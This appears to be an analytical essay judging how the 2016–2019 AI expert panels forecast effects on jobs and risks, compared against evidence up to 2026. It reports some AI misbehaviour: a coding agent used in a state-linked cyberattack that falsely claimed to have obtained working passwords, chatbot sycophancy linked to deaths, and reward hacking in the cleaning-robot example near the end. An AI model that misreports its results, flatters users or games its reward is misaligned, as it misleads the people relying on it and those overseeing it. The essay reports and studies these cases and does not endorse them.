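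Counting tasks explains only part of the gap. Three studies used the same OECD survey but reached different figures for Britain, all cited in the British review: 10% from Arntz and colleagues, 12% from a later OECD study and 30% from PwC. The results depend heavily on the statistical method and the cut-off. The later OECD study gave another 25% of British jobs a 50% to 70% chance of automation, so lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would have raised its figure to 37%. Arntz and colleagues also started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any mistake in the original 70 labels carried over into their lower estimate.

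The British group handled the question of jobs sensibly. It reported an emerging consensus that 10–30% of British jobs were highly automatable over two decades, and suggested that such studies might be most useful for starting a discussion about which jobs were at risk. The Royal Society's announcement, *The impact of AI on work* (2018), warned that eye-catching figures could give the false impression that AI meant the end of work. A job that a machine could do may survive for years, because employers may not buy the machine, or because it makes a product cheaper and customers may buy enough more of it to keep people employed. To show how slow the effects can be, the group cited an estimate that without James Watt's steam engine of 1769, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. It also warned that workers can wait a long time to share in the gains, since British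 wages stagnated for decades early in the Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose.

The American committee was less thorough on this point. It discussed Frey and Osborne's 47% and a preliminary study suggesting that leading systems had the skill level needed for 81% of American jobs, but it did not discuss the OECD's 9%. It did note that Frey and Osborne had considered only what was technically possible, and it cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could fully automate 5% of jobs.

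McKinsey's researchers had also estimated that machines could do 45% of all work activities, and that the figure would rise to 58% if software could handle language as well as the median person. That condition now looks like the most important in the literature. The committee reported it in its chapter on data and methods but left it out of its summary and findings.

### Employment up to 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that large-scale job losses had not yet appeared in overall employment data, although a third of the organisations surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year.

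Drivers have mostly kept their jobs, and radiologists are still in demand. In December 2016, White House economists suggested that autonomous vehicles could replace more than 80% of America's 1.7 million tractor-trailer drivers within two decades, according to Transport Topics' *Researchers Ponder Effects of Automation on Drivers*. Half of that time has passed, and by 2024 the number of these drivers had risen to about two million.

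The clearest signs of trouble are among young people in office jobs. According to Stanford HAI, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from 2024. Brynjolfsson co-wrote the best-known study of this group, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. The study used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare age groups across occupations ranked by how much of the work AI could do, while allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

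Other researchers looked for disruption and found little. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread, and that some of the shift had begun before the release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. They found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 1%.

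These results may all be correct. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of employment, a 20% fall among them removes 0.4% of all jobs, which is easy to miss in national figures. The Danish study was mainly about people who already had jobs, so it would miss many graduates whom nobody hired. However, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson's method accounts for a slump that affects everyone at a firm, but not for a firm's decision to save money by hiring fewer juniors. AI probably explains some of the fall, though nobody has shown how much.

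### Programmers, freelancers and productivity

Programmers have adopted AI as fast as anyone, and studies of their output show why automating tasks need not remove jobs in proportion. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

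The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a code change is only one step towards a product. If coding takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times faster. With *k* = 2.8, a 30% gain in releases implies that coding was about 36% of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. This is only an illustration, since firms may also have used the extra code to improve existing products. But it is the mechanism that the panels had in mind when they predicted that AI would change tasks before it replaced jobs.

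The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whole projects instead. They gave AI agents real freelance assignments in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and had people judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

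Frey and Osborne had to guess from job descriptions what machines could do, whereas this index measures it directly. It covers only work that someone can do alone at a computer from a written brief, so it leaves out nursing and plumbing, as well as the time a freelancer spends finding clients and working out what they want. Even so, the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Most employment studies therefore describe the effects of much less capable systems, and labour data from 2025 are a weak guide to 2027.

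Economists disagree just as much about productivity. Stanford HAI cites gains of 14–15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output, but describes the evidence for whole economies as early and mixed. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that firms would profitably hand about 4.6% of tasks to AI within ten years, at an average cost saving of about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of under 0.7% over the decade. Others expected American growth to rise from 1.4% to 3% a year, which would make the economy about 17% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

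Most of that difference comes from assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over. Acemoglu's 4.6% looks low after two years of rapid progress, but firms have been slow to use the newest tools. In nearly every business function, fewer than a tenth of organisations used AI agents in 2025. Official statistics may also miss part of the benefit. AI100's panel noted in 2016 that GDP measures free digital goods poorly. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, or roughly 0.6% of GDP.

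### The same co-chairs, seven years later

Congress asked for a second study, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell chaired that one too. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), released in November 2024, is the best evidence of how the first committee's leaders changed their views.

They changed their minds most about whose work was exposed to AI. The new committee expected AI to match or exceed people soon at summarising documents, writing some legal and business texts, and producing slides and illustrations. It thought this would erode the value of what it called "elite expertise". Robots were advancing more slowly, so it expected the automation of package delivery and cooking in busy restaurants to come later. Skilled trades and care work might become more valuable. The committee now thought doctors would keep their jobs and get help from diagnostic systems.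 According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Could Double Productivity Within Decade, Top Researchers Say* (2025), the co-chairs repeated the point about documents and illustrations at a webinar in January 2025 and urged governments to prepare for a wide range of outcomes.

In its chapter on the workforce, the National Academies' committee also dropped the number of jobs as its main question and asked what would happen to the market value of expertise. A London taxi driver's memory of the streets, for example, lost value when phones could give directions. After Uber arrived, there were as many cabbies as before, but their earnings fell by about 10%, which a count of jobs would not have shown.

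In 2017 the first committee called studies like Frey and Osborne's provocative and systematic. The second committee wrote, "No such occupational apocalypse has come to pass." Its main evidence was that Frey and Osborne had given accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at least a 97% chance of computerisation, yet employment in these services had grown by 19% in seven years.

That verdict is a little unfair. Frey and Osborne spoke of a decade or two from 2013, so their period runs to 2033. The growth figure also appears to cover all staff at firms that sell accounting services, including those who are not accountants, and to leave out bookkeeping clerks at other companies. But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace high-risk occupations "relatively soon", so readers had some reason to take that as a forecast.

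Some of the advice hardly changed. In 2017 the National Academies' committee asked for better data on technology and work, including an index of AI progress. *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024) announced the second report with a call to track AI's effects on workers in near real time. The second committee still would not predict total employment, and thought weak demand for labour was more likely to lower pay than to reduce the number of jobs. It also thought AI was unlikely to outcompete people in nearly every field soon. It made that judgement before the jump in the *Remote Labor Index*, but the employment data have not yet contradicted it.

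### Direction, timing and people

All three groups were right about the direction of change, but they deserve only modest credit because "some jobs lost, some created, many changed" would describe almost any outcome short of mass unemployment. AI100's claim that AI would replace tasks before whole jobs was more specific and has held up well. Its warning that most people's labour could lose its value gave no date and remains unresolved.

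The groups did worst at predicting who would feel the effects first. They relied on research linking automation to low pay and routine work, which was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but they underestimated how soon software would handle language. Customer-service staff, many of them modestly paid, fit this pattern, but software developers don't. The groups also sorted workers by occupation, pay and education, and gave little attention to experience. AI100's remark about first-year lawyers came closest to what researchers now see, which is AI doing the simpler work that employers used to give beginners.

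| Panel | Direction | Timing | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 | Right: tasks have gone before jobs | Wrong on drivers, right that most change would be gradual | Partly right: too worried about drivers and gardeners, but alert to junior lawyers and, in the long run, to office work |
| National Academies, 2017 | Right, but hard to get wrong | Partly right: driverless taxis have spread within the decade, but trucking has barely changed | Partly right: paralegal research was a good choice, radiologists and truckers were not |
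| Royal Society and British Academy, 2018 | Right, but hard to get wrong | Still open: the 10–30% estimate runs to about 2038 | Partly right: care and skilled manual work have held up, but AI reached graduates' jobs sooner than expected |

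## Which risks did they put first or leave out, and which arrived?

Apart from jobs, the panels worried most about biased or unexplained decisions, loss of privacy, accidents involving cars and robots, and a public too suspicious to accept AI. Each of those harms has since happened somewhere, although accidents have stayed rare. But the panels gave little space to several dangers that experts stress in 2026, including AI-assisted hacking, faked recordings and the strain data centres put on power supplies.

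### What the panels put first

No panel ranked its worries, so the order has to come from what each one put in its summary, headings and recommendations.

In 2016, AI100's panel named a main challenge for each domain it covered. These included building safe, reliable hardware for cars and home robots, working smoothly with human experts in hospitals and schools, and gaining public trust in policing and in help to poor communities. The panel also wanted to overcome workers' fear of being pushed aside, and it worried that AI-driven entertainment would reduce contact between people. Most of these are obstacles to spreading AI rather than harms it might do. The panel did warn that predictive policing could lead police to target innocent people, but in its summary it treated policing mainly as a problem of winning trust.

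The panel's policy chapter is closer to a list of harms, and it gives the most attention to bias, privacy and legal liability. The panel explained that a program can discriminate without data on anyone's race, because another fact, such as a zip code, can stand in for it. It asked whom a court should hold responsible when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, since criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. It also noted that people respond to human-like machines much as they do to people, and wondered whether anyone would still enjoy solitude with such machines in their homes and hospital rooms.

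When AI100's second report came out in 2021, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said that the first had "only briefly addressed risks and challenges" (quoted in ActuIA, 2021). Her criticism is fair to the first report's overview, which dwells on benefits, but less fair to its policy chapter, which fills eight of the 52 pages.

The Royal Society's working group had similar concerns. It wanted learning systems to be fair, private, secure and easier to interpret, and it wanted postgraduate students of machine learning to be trained in ethics. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS response to House of Lords AI committee inquiry* (2017) also gave high priority to data ethics and public engagement, and called for professional standards in data science.

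The final edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) sets out eight principles. Designers should respect human rights, aim for well-being, give people control over their data and show that a system works as intended. They should also make it possible to find out why a system made a decision and who is responsible for it, guard against misuse, and specify the skills operators need. Misuse has its own principle in this document, while the AI100 panel covered it in a few sentences.

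### What the public told the Royal Society

The Royal Society was the only one of these bodies to commission substantial research on what the public feared. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) reports a survey of 978 people and a series of longer discussions with members of the public about particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, driverless cars and policing. The discussions mattered because so few people had heard of machine learning that a questionnaire alone would have collected many opinions formed on the spot.

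Nearly a third of those surveyed thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and 36% thought the two were balanced. Digital Watch's *UK Royal Society calls for careful stewardship over machine learning* reports four recurring worries. People feared that machines would injure someone, for instance in a car crash, or replace them at work. They also feared that services would become less personal and that systems would narrow their choices, for example by steering shoppers towards one product. DataEthics lists both replacement and over-reliance on machines.

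Physical harm worried people most. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that they rated robots in the home and self-driving cars as riskier than software used by police or hospitals. The participants, or perhaps the researchers, called this difference "embodiment". However, according to UKAuthority's *Machine learning has wide potential in public services*, the research found no "no go areas", and attitudes depended on what a system was for.

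In slides from November 2017, the Royal Society put the wider project's reach at 60,000 digital interactions and 15,000 face-to-face encounters. Those numbers measure publicity more than opinion, and the findings come from far fewer people. The slides also list questions that people ask about new technology, including who benefits, who carries the risks and who pays. These questions have aged better than the ranking of robots above software, because the worst documented harms of the next few years came mostly from software.

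### Which of those harms arrived?

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counted a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. Individual cases are a better test of the panels' list of risks, because such counts depend on what journalists notice and how many people use AI, and they give a trivial chatbot error the same weight as a death.

**Bias.** In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It didn't use race but predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were.

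Suppose the program selects anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. If the health system spends $1,000 per unit of illness on white patients and $800 on Black patients, a white patient qualifies at 10 units of illness, but a Black patient must reach 12.5. In the real data, correcting the fault would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

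AI100's panel had warned about facts that stand in for race and data that reflect old prejudices. The bias in this case came from what the designers had set the program to predict, which is harder to spot by checking its inputs. But the panel had also argued that programs are easier to audit than people, and this case supports that argument. The researchers found the bias by comparing the program's scores with medical records, and the program's maker then worked with them to reduce it.

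**Opaque decisions and accountability.** From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning system to flag childcare benefit claims that might be wrong. The system considered, among other things, whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the claims it flagged, but it gave no reason for a high score. The authority wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters, often demanding that they repay years of benefits, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The system was only part of the cause, because officials applied the law so harshly that they would have ruined some of these families without any software.

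Courts have also begun to answer AI100's question about crashes, though not consistently. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the person at the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a death involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

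The panels were right to worry about surveillance, but AI100's panel mostly imagined cameras and drones run by cities. Clearview AI, an American company, instead copied photographs that people had posted online themselves and sold police a tool for finding anyone's face among them. When the Dutch data protection regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, the company's database held more than 30 billion images.

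Physical accidents have been few compared with the public's fears. In 2024 the American road safety regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Tesla's Autopilot, after reviewing 956 crashes over more than five years. About 40,000 people die on American roads every year. Autopilot needs a human driver to pay attention, so many of the Autopilot deaths are better evidence of how drivers and software share control than of how safe driverless cars are. Household robots have done no comparable damage, partly because few people own robots capable of it.

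AI100's panel feared that public suspicion would slow AI down. The share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI did rise, from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up, estimates that more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. People can distrust AI and still use it, particularly when it is free. Opposition has affected data centres more than software. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

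**Less human contact.** In a trial published in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest daily users were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may have used it more, so the evidence for this risk is weaker than the evidence for bias.

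AI100's panel also mentioned that people might lose skills once machines took them over, as children had with mental arithmetic. A study in Polish clinics gives this some support. Doctors there had grown used to AI that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced the system. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

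### The list experts give in 2026

AI100 published its third report on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12. The panel drew out 12 takeaways, as listed by Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*:

1. Scaling drove the main advances since 2021, but is running short of data and computing power.
2. AI is transforming creative work, mathematics and software.
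3. It is speeding up science and raising new problems there.
4. Investment is unprecedented, may be a bubble, and strains energy and water supplies.
5. A few American and Chinese organisations dominate the most advanced AI.
6. Cybersecurity is a major area of risk.
7. Military AI has become a powerful force in real wars.
8. People can no longer assume that photographs and recordings are genuine.
9. The public has had little say.
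10. Risks once seen as science fiction are emerging, and older ethical concerns need more attention.
11. Governance is fragmented, with little agreement between states.
12. Few people predicted the pace of the past five years.

The table checks the earlier reports against eight of the dangers in this list. It leaves out the two studies of work, because they were asked to cover only jobs and related technology. "Prominent" means a risk had its own section, principle or recommendation, and "passing" means it got a few sentences at most. "No" means the risk doesn't appear in the report's summary, recommendations or main discussion of risks.

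| Danger stressed in 2026 | AI100, 2016 | JASON, 2017 | Royal Society, 2017 | IEEE, 2016–2019 | Cybersecurity workshop, 2019 | AAAI roadmap, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Passing, mostly as defence | Passing | Passing | Passing | Prominent | Passing |
| Military use | Out of scope | Prominent, mainly as a use | No | Prominent in drafts only | Passing | Prominent, mainly as a use |
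| Fabricated images and audio | No | No | No | No | Prominent | Passing |
| Concentration of power | Passing | No | Passing | Passing | No | Prominent, for researchers' access |
| Energy and investment | No | No | No | Passing, on the environment | No | No |
| Fragmented governance | Passing, but favoured separate rules | No | Passing, but favoured separate rules | Prominent | No | Passing |
| Little public say | Passing | No | Prominent | Passing | No | No |
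| Risks once called science fiction | Dismissed | Dismissed | No | Prominent in drafts only | No | No |

Some of these grades are debatable. The Royal Society's group included a short section on "security and control", but the section was mainly about protecting learning systems, so the table lists AI-assisted attack as a passing concern. AI100's panel mentioned concentrated power several times, including in its overview, and a generous grader could call that risk prominent.

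AI100's panel discussed none of the eight risks at length, but gave most of them a sentence or two. It observed that AI expertise and data were becoming concentrated in a few large companies. It imagined media conglomerates acting as "Big Brothers", able to control what each person sees. It also noted that campaigners were already using social media bots and automated phone calls designed to suppress votes. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

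#### Weapons

The most obvious omission from AI100's report is military use, which the Standing Committee had ruled out of scope. The committee can't have overlooked the issue, since it wrote that military AI could be destabilising and deserved careful attention. It wrote the report's charge in the summer of 2015, and that July thousands of researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons.

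Later wars have shown how much the study left out. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that soldiers often spent only about 20 seconds checking a name. The army denied that the system chose targets and said analysts reviewed each one independently. Even by the army's account, software helped organise the information people used to decide whom to kill.

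#### Fabricated recordings

Neither AI100's panel nor the Royal Society's group made fabricated images a leading concern. Researchers had invented the main technique of the time, generative adversarial networks, in 2014. One neural network learns to produce fakes while another learns to tell them from real examples, until the fakes become convincing. But in 2016 the images were small and blurry, and the word "deepfake" dates only from late 2017.

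The AI100 panel's optimism on the same subject is harder to excuse, because it suggested that AI could make politics more transparent by establishing "who said what, when". Easily made fakes have had the opposite effect, since a politician can now dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery. Fakes have also made fraud easier. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all fakes.

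#### Electricity and money

No panel paid much attention to how much electricity AI would need. AI100's Standing Committee considered the environment when planning the first study, but didn't make it one of the eight domains. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and could use more than twice as much in 2030. The 2026 panel found that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, accounted for over 15% of the American stock market's gains in 2025, and that AI was "not yet paying its way", according to Constantin.

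The early panels had little reason to expect this. The first good public evidence came in May 2018, when OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year (2^(12/3.4)). No trend like that could continue for long without enormous amounts of money and electricity. AAAI's roadmap, written with this evidence available, predicted that universities would fall behind. It called for a national infrastructure of shared data and computing power for academic research, but treated the problem as one of access.

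#### Separate rules for separate sectors

The earlier panels recommended, and may have helped bring about, part of what the 2026 panel regrets about governance. AI100's panel agreed that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", because AI had no clear definition and the risks differed from one field to another. The Royal Society's group also advised against rules for machine learning in general and preferred to let each sector handle its own cases.

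Relying on sector rules made sense for systems built for a single task. A medical regulator can judge a program that reads scans, and a transport regulator can judge a car. Sector rules suit general-purpose models less well, because the same model may write code, advise a patient and help someone plan a burglary, and no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. The advice followed from the premise of "careful, unique construction", so the case for relying only on sector rules weakened when that premise failed. But the 2026 panel also complained about disagreement between states, which the earlier advice did not cause.

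The Royal Society did best on public involvement. It called for continuing engagement between researchers and the public, and asked funders to pay for it. According to Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017), the Society said "careful stewardship" was urgently needed over the following ten years if everyone in the UK was to benefit. Nine of those years have passed, and the complaint that the public has had little say suggests few governments or companies took the advice.

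### The cybersecurity workshop

In 2016 AI100's panel mentioned cybersecurity in one sentence of its chapter on public safety, saying that machine learning was "making an impact". The panel meant defensive uses, such as filtering spam. But machines could already attack software too, as a DARPA contest in Las Vegas showed that August. Seven computers looked for flaws in one another's software, wrote programs to exploit them and repaired their own software, without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams and finished last.

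The National Academies' workshop of 12 and 13 March 2019 covered the subject much more fully. Johnson and Grumbling's proceedings discuss AI as a tool for defenders and attackers, ways to fool or corrupt an AI system, and deepfakes. Two of the dangers that AI100 stresses in 2026 were therefore main topics at the workshop more than seven years earlier.

Hackers' tools have changed a great deal since then. Older programs mostly looked for flaws by fuzzing, or feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs until one made it crash. A person usually had to work out whether the crash was useful. An agent built on a language model can read the source code, identify a likely weakness, and keep revising an attack until it works. Fuzzing is still useful, and these agents can run fuzzers themselves.

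In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did 80–90% of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. The agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers still had to check its results.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could secure their own software. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. That same month Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable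 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

Simple arithmetic shows why it helps to give defenders a head start. Suppose a company's software has *n* hidden flaws, and an attacker has a chance *p* of finding and exploiting each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attack works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a company's software has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance (*p*) of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 63%. If better AI raises *p* to 5%, that chance rises to 99.4%. But if the company uses the same AI first and repairs 90 of the flaws, the chance falls to 40%. The order in which the two sides get the tool clearly matters, although real flaws are not independent or equally serious, and many organisations take months to install a repair.

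Rapid repairs can also cause problems. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), the US director of national intelligence said that month that patching flaws found by AI had caused an outage at the National Security Agency. The director's office had sponsored the 2019 workshop.

The workshop chose its subject well, but it can't count as a successful forecast by the National Academies, which endorsed none of the opinions in the proceedings. It would also be unfair to hold AI100's panel to the same standard, because the workshop took place two and a half years later, covered only one subject, and had as its sponsor an office whose job is to think about attacks. Those advantages probably explain more of the difference between the workshop and the panel than better foresight does. They also suggest that a government that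 wants warning of a particular danger should ask about it specifically.

### Is the 2026 list only one panel's opinion?

The takeaways in the 2026 report are the judgements of twelve people, so they can't be treated as facts for grading the earlier panels. AI100 also asked the twelve to compare developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessment. This favours new dangers over old ones that persisted, such as bias and privacy, which the early panels put first. As a result, those panels look worse than they should. The twelve partly correct for this by saying that existing ethical concerns need more attention.

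The United Nations panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, offers a check. Its 40 members come from countries as different as Cabo Verde, Japan and Chile, and its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Wooldridge and his fellow AI100 panellists Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker are not members.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named most of the same dangers in its preliminary report of July 2026. It described criminals using AI in cyber-attacks, persuasive fakes that erode a "shared reality", and wealth and power concentrating in a few firms and countries. By its figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It found that AI rules are fragmented and rarely tested for effectiveness, and warned that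 nobody has reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

Two groups with different members therefore agree on most of the list, though their agreement isn't fully independent because they read much of the same research and news. The UN panel doesn't cover weapons, because the General Assembly confined it to non-military uses. AI100's Standing Committee had also set the subject aside in 2015.

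The UN panel also emphasizes some harms that appear in neither AI100's takeaways nor the main lists of 2016 to 2019. It begins its account of the risks with damage to users' mental health, and it stresses AI-generated sexual images of women and children.

### Companions and sexual fakes

Conversation with machines became more human-like, as AI100's panel had predicted, and many people became attached to the machines. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. It estimated that the same percentage had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

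These figures don't show that chatbots cause such distress, since people already in distress may turn to them for help, and some may get it. The clearest evidence of harm comes from individual cases. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI links several severe incidents, including deaths, to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company in 2024. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

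Sexual fakes have grown faster. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but probably not a more than 250-fold increase. None of the early panels made this a leading risk. To do so, they would have had to foresee both convincing fakes and software that anyone could run at home.

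AI companions were easier to foresee, and several groups anticipated them. In 2009, AAAI's Asilomar panel asked about machines that seem to care, and AI100's panel later noted that people treat human-like machines as human. IEEE went furthest, with a chapter in its 2019 edition on affective computing, meaning systems that recognise, express or influence emotions. IEEE discussed intimate relationships with machines and the risk that these systems would manipulate their users or cut them off from other people, and it recommended that designers make the systems' limits plain. By then Replika, a companion chatbot, had been available for more than a year.

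## Did anyone outside the panels judge better at the time?

Many people outside the panels made forecasts or warned about AI in the same years, using much the same public evidence. A panel deserves blame for a mistake mainly if some of these people avoided it.

### What 352 researchers expected

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, while AI100's panel was revising its draft. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences, and that 352 replied.

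The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged answers gave a 10% chance of this by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. These figures were more useful than anything the panels told their readers, because they showed that general AI was probably far off but might not be.

The dates depended heavily on the question, however. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so they can't reach the jobs milestone later than the tasks one. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about every occupation, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2138. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 10% for all tasks but 0.01% for all occupations. Answers also varied by where respondents had taken their first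 degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

The forecasts for single tasks are easier to check. The table gives the year by which respondents thought AI had an even chance of being able to do each task.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Late |
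| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2022 | Still difficult for robots in October 2026 | Late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Leading language models can do this for most popular languages | About right |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2024 | Achieved by February 2023 | Early |
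| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an advanced US history exam in 2023 | Early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, on which the best human scored 90 | About 25 years early |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | About 2060 | AI settled major conjectures in 2026, though people had posed them | More than 30 years early, apart from devising the theorems |

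The laundry verdict comes from Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (October 2026). The two verdicts for February 2023 come from Levermore, who judged that AI had achieved ten of the survey's 32 tasks by then, compared with the roughly nine that the forecasts implied. Levermore also found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics, so the researchers made much the same error as the panels.

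The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, which Levermore considers fairly good. But consider someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would fall, and so gave each of them a 28% chance. With ten successes and 22 failures, that person would have scored

[10 × (1 − 0.28)² + 22 × (0.28 − 0)²] ÷ 32 ≈ 0.216

which is almost the same. The researchers were good at judging how much would happen overall, but their views about particular tasks added little to the score. Levermore's rounding does treat them a little harshly. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which tasks were easier.

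They also understood what drives progress better than their dates suggest. Some of them were asked how much less progress AI would have made if the cost of computing had fallen only fivefold over the previous decade, instead of twentyfold. The median answer was 50% less. The median was also 50% for half as much progress in algorithms, and 30% for half as many hours of research. So in 2016 these specialists already credited hardware about as much as algorithms. Few seem to have concluded that much more hardware might bring the mathematics dates forward by decades.

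The survey also shared the panels' main blind spot. Respondents considered 32 tasks separately and did not have to say whether a single system might do a dozen of them.

### Papers from safety researchers

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out to make the debate about dangerous AI more practical. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five ways in which a learning system might cause an accident, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate them:

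- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking.** It scores well by cheating, for example by hiding a mess.
- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't check every decision, such as whether to throw out a stray phone.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned on a factory floor are dangerous in an office.

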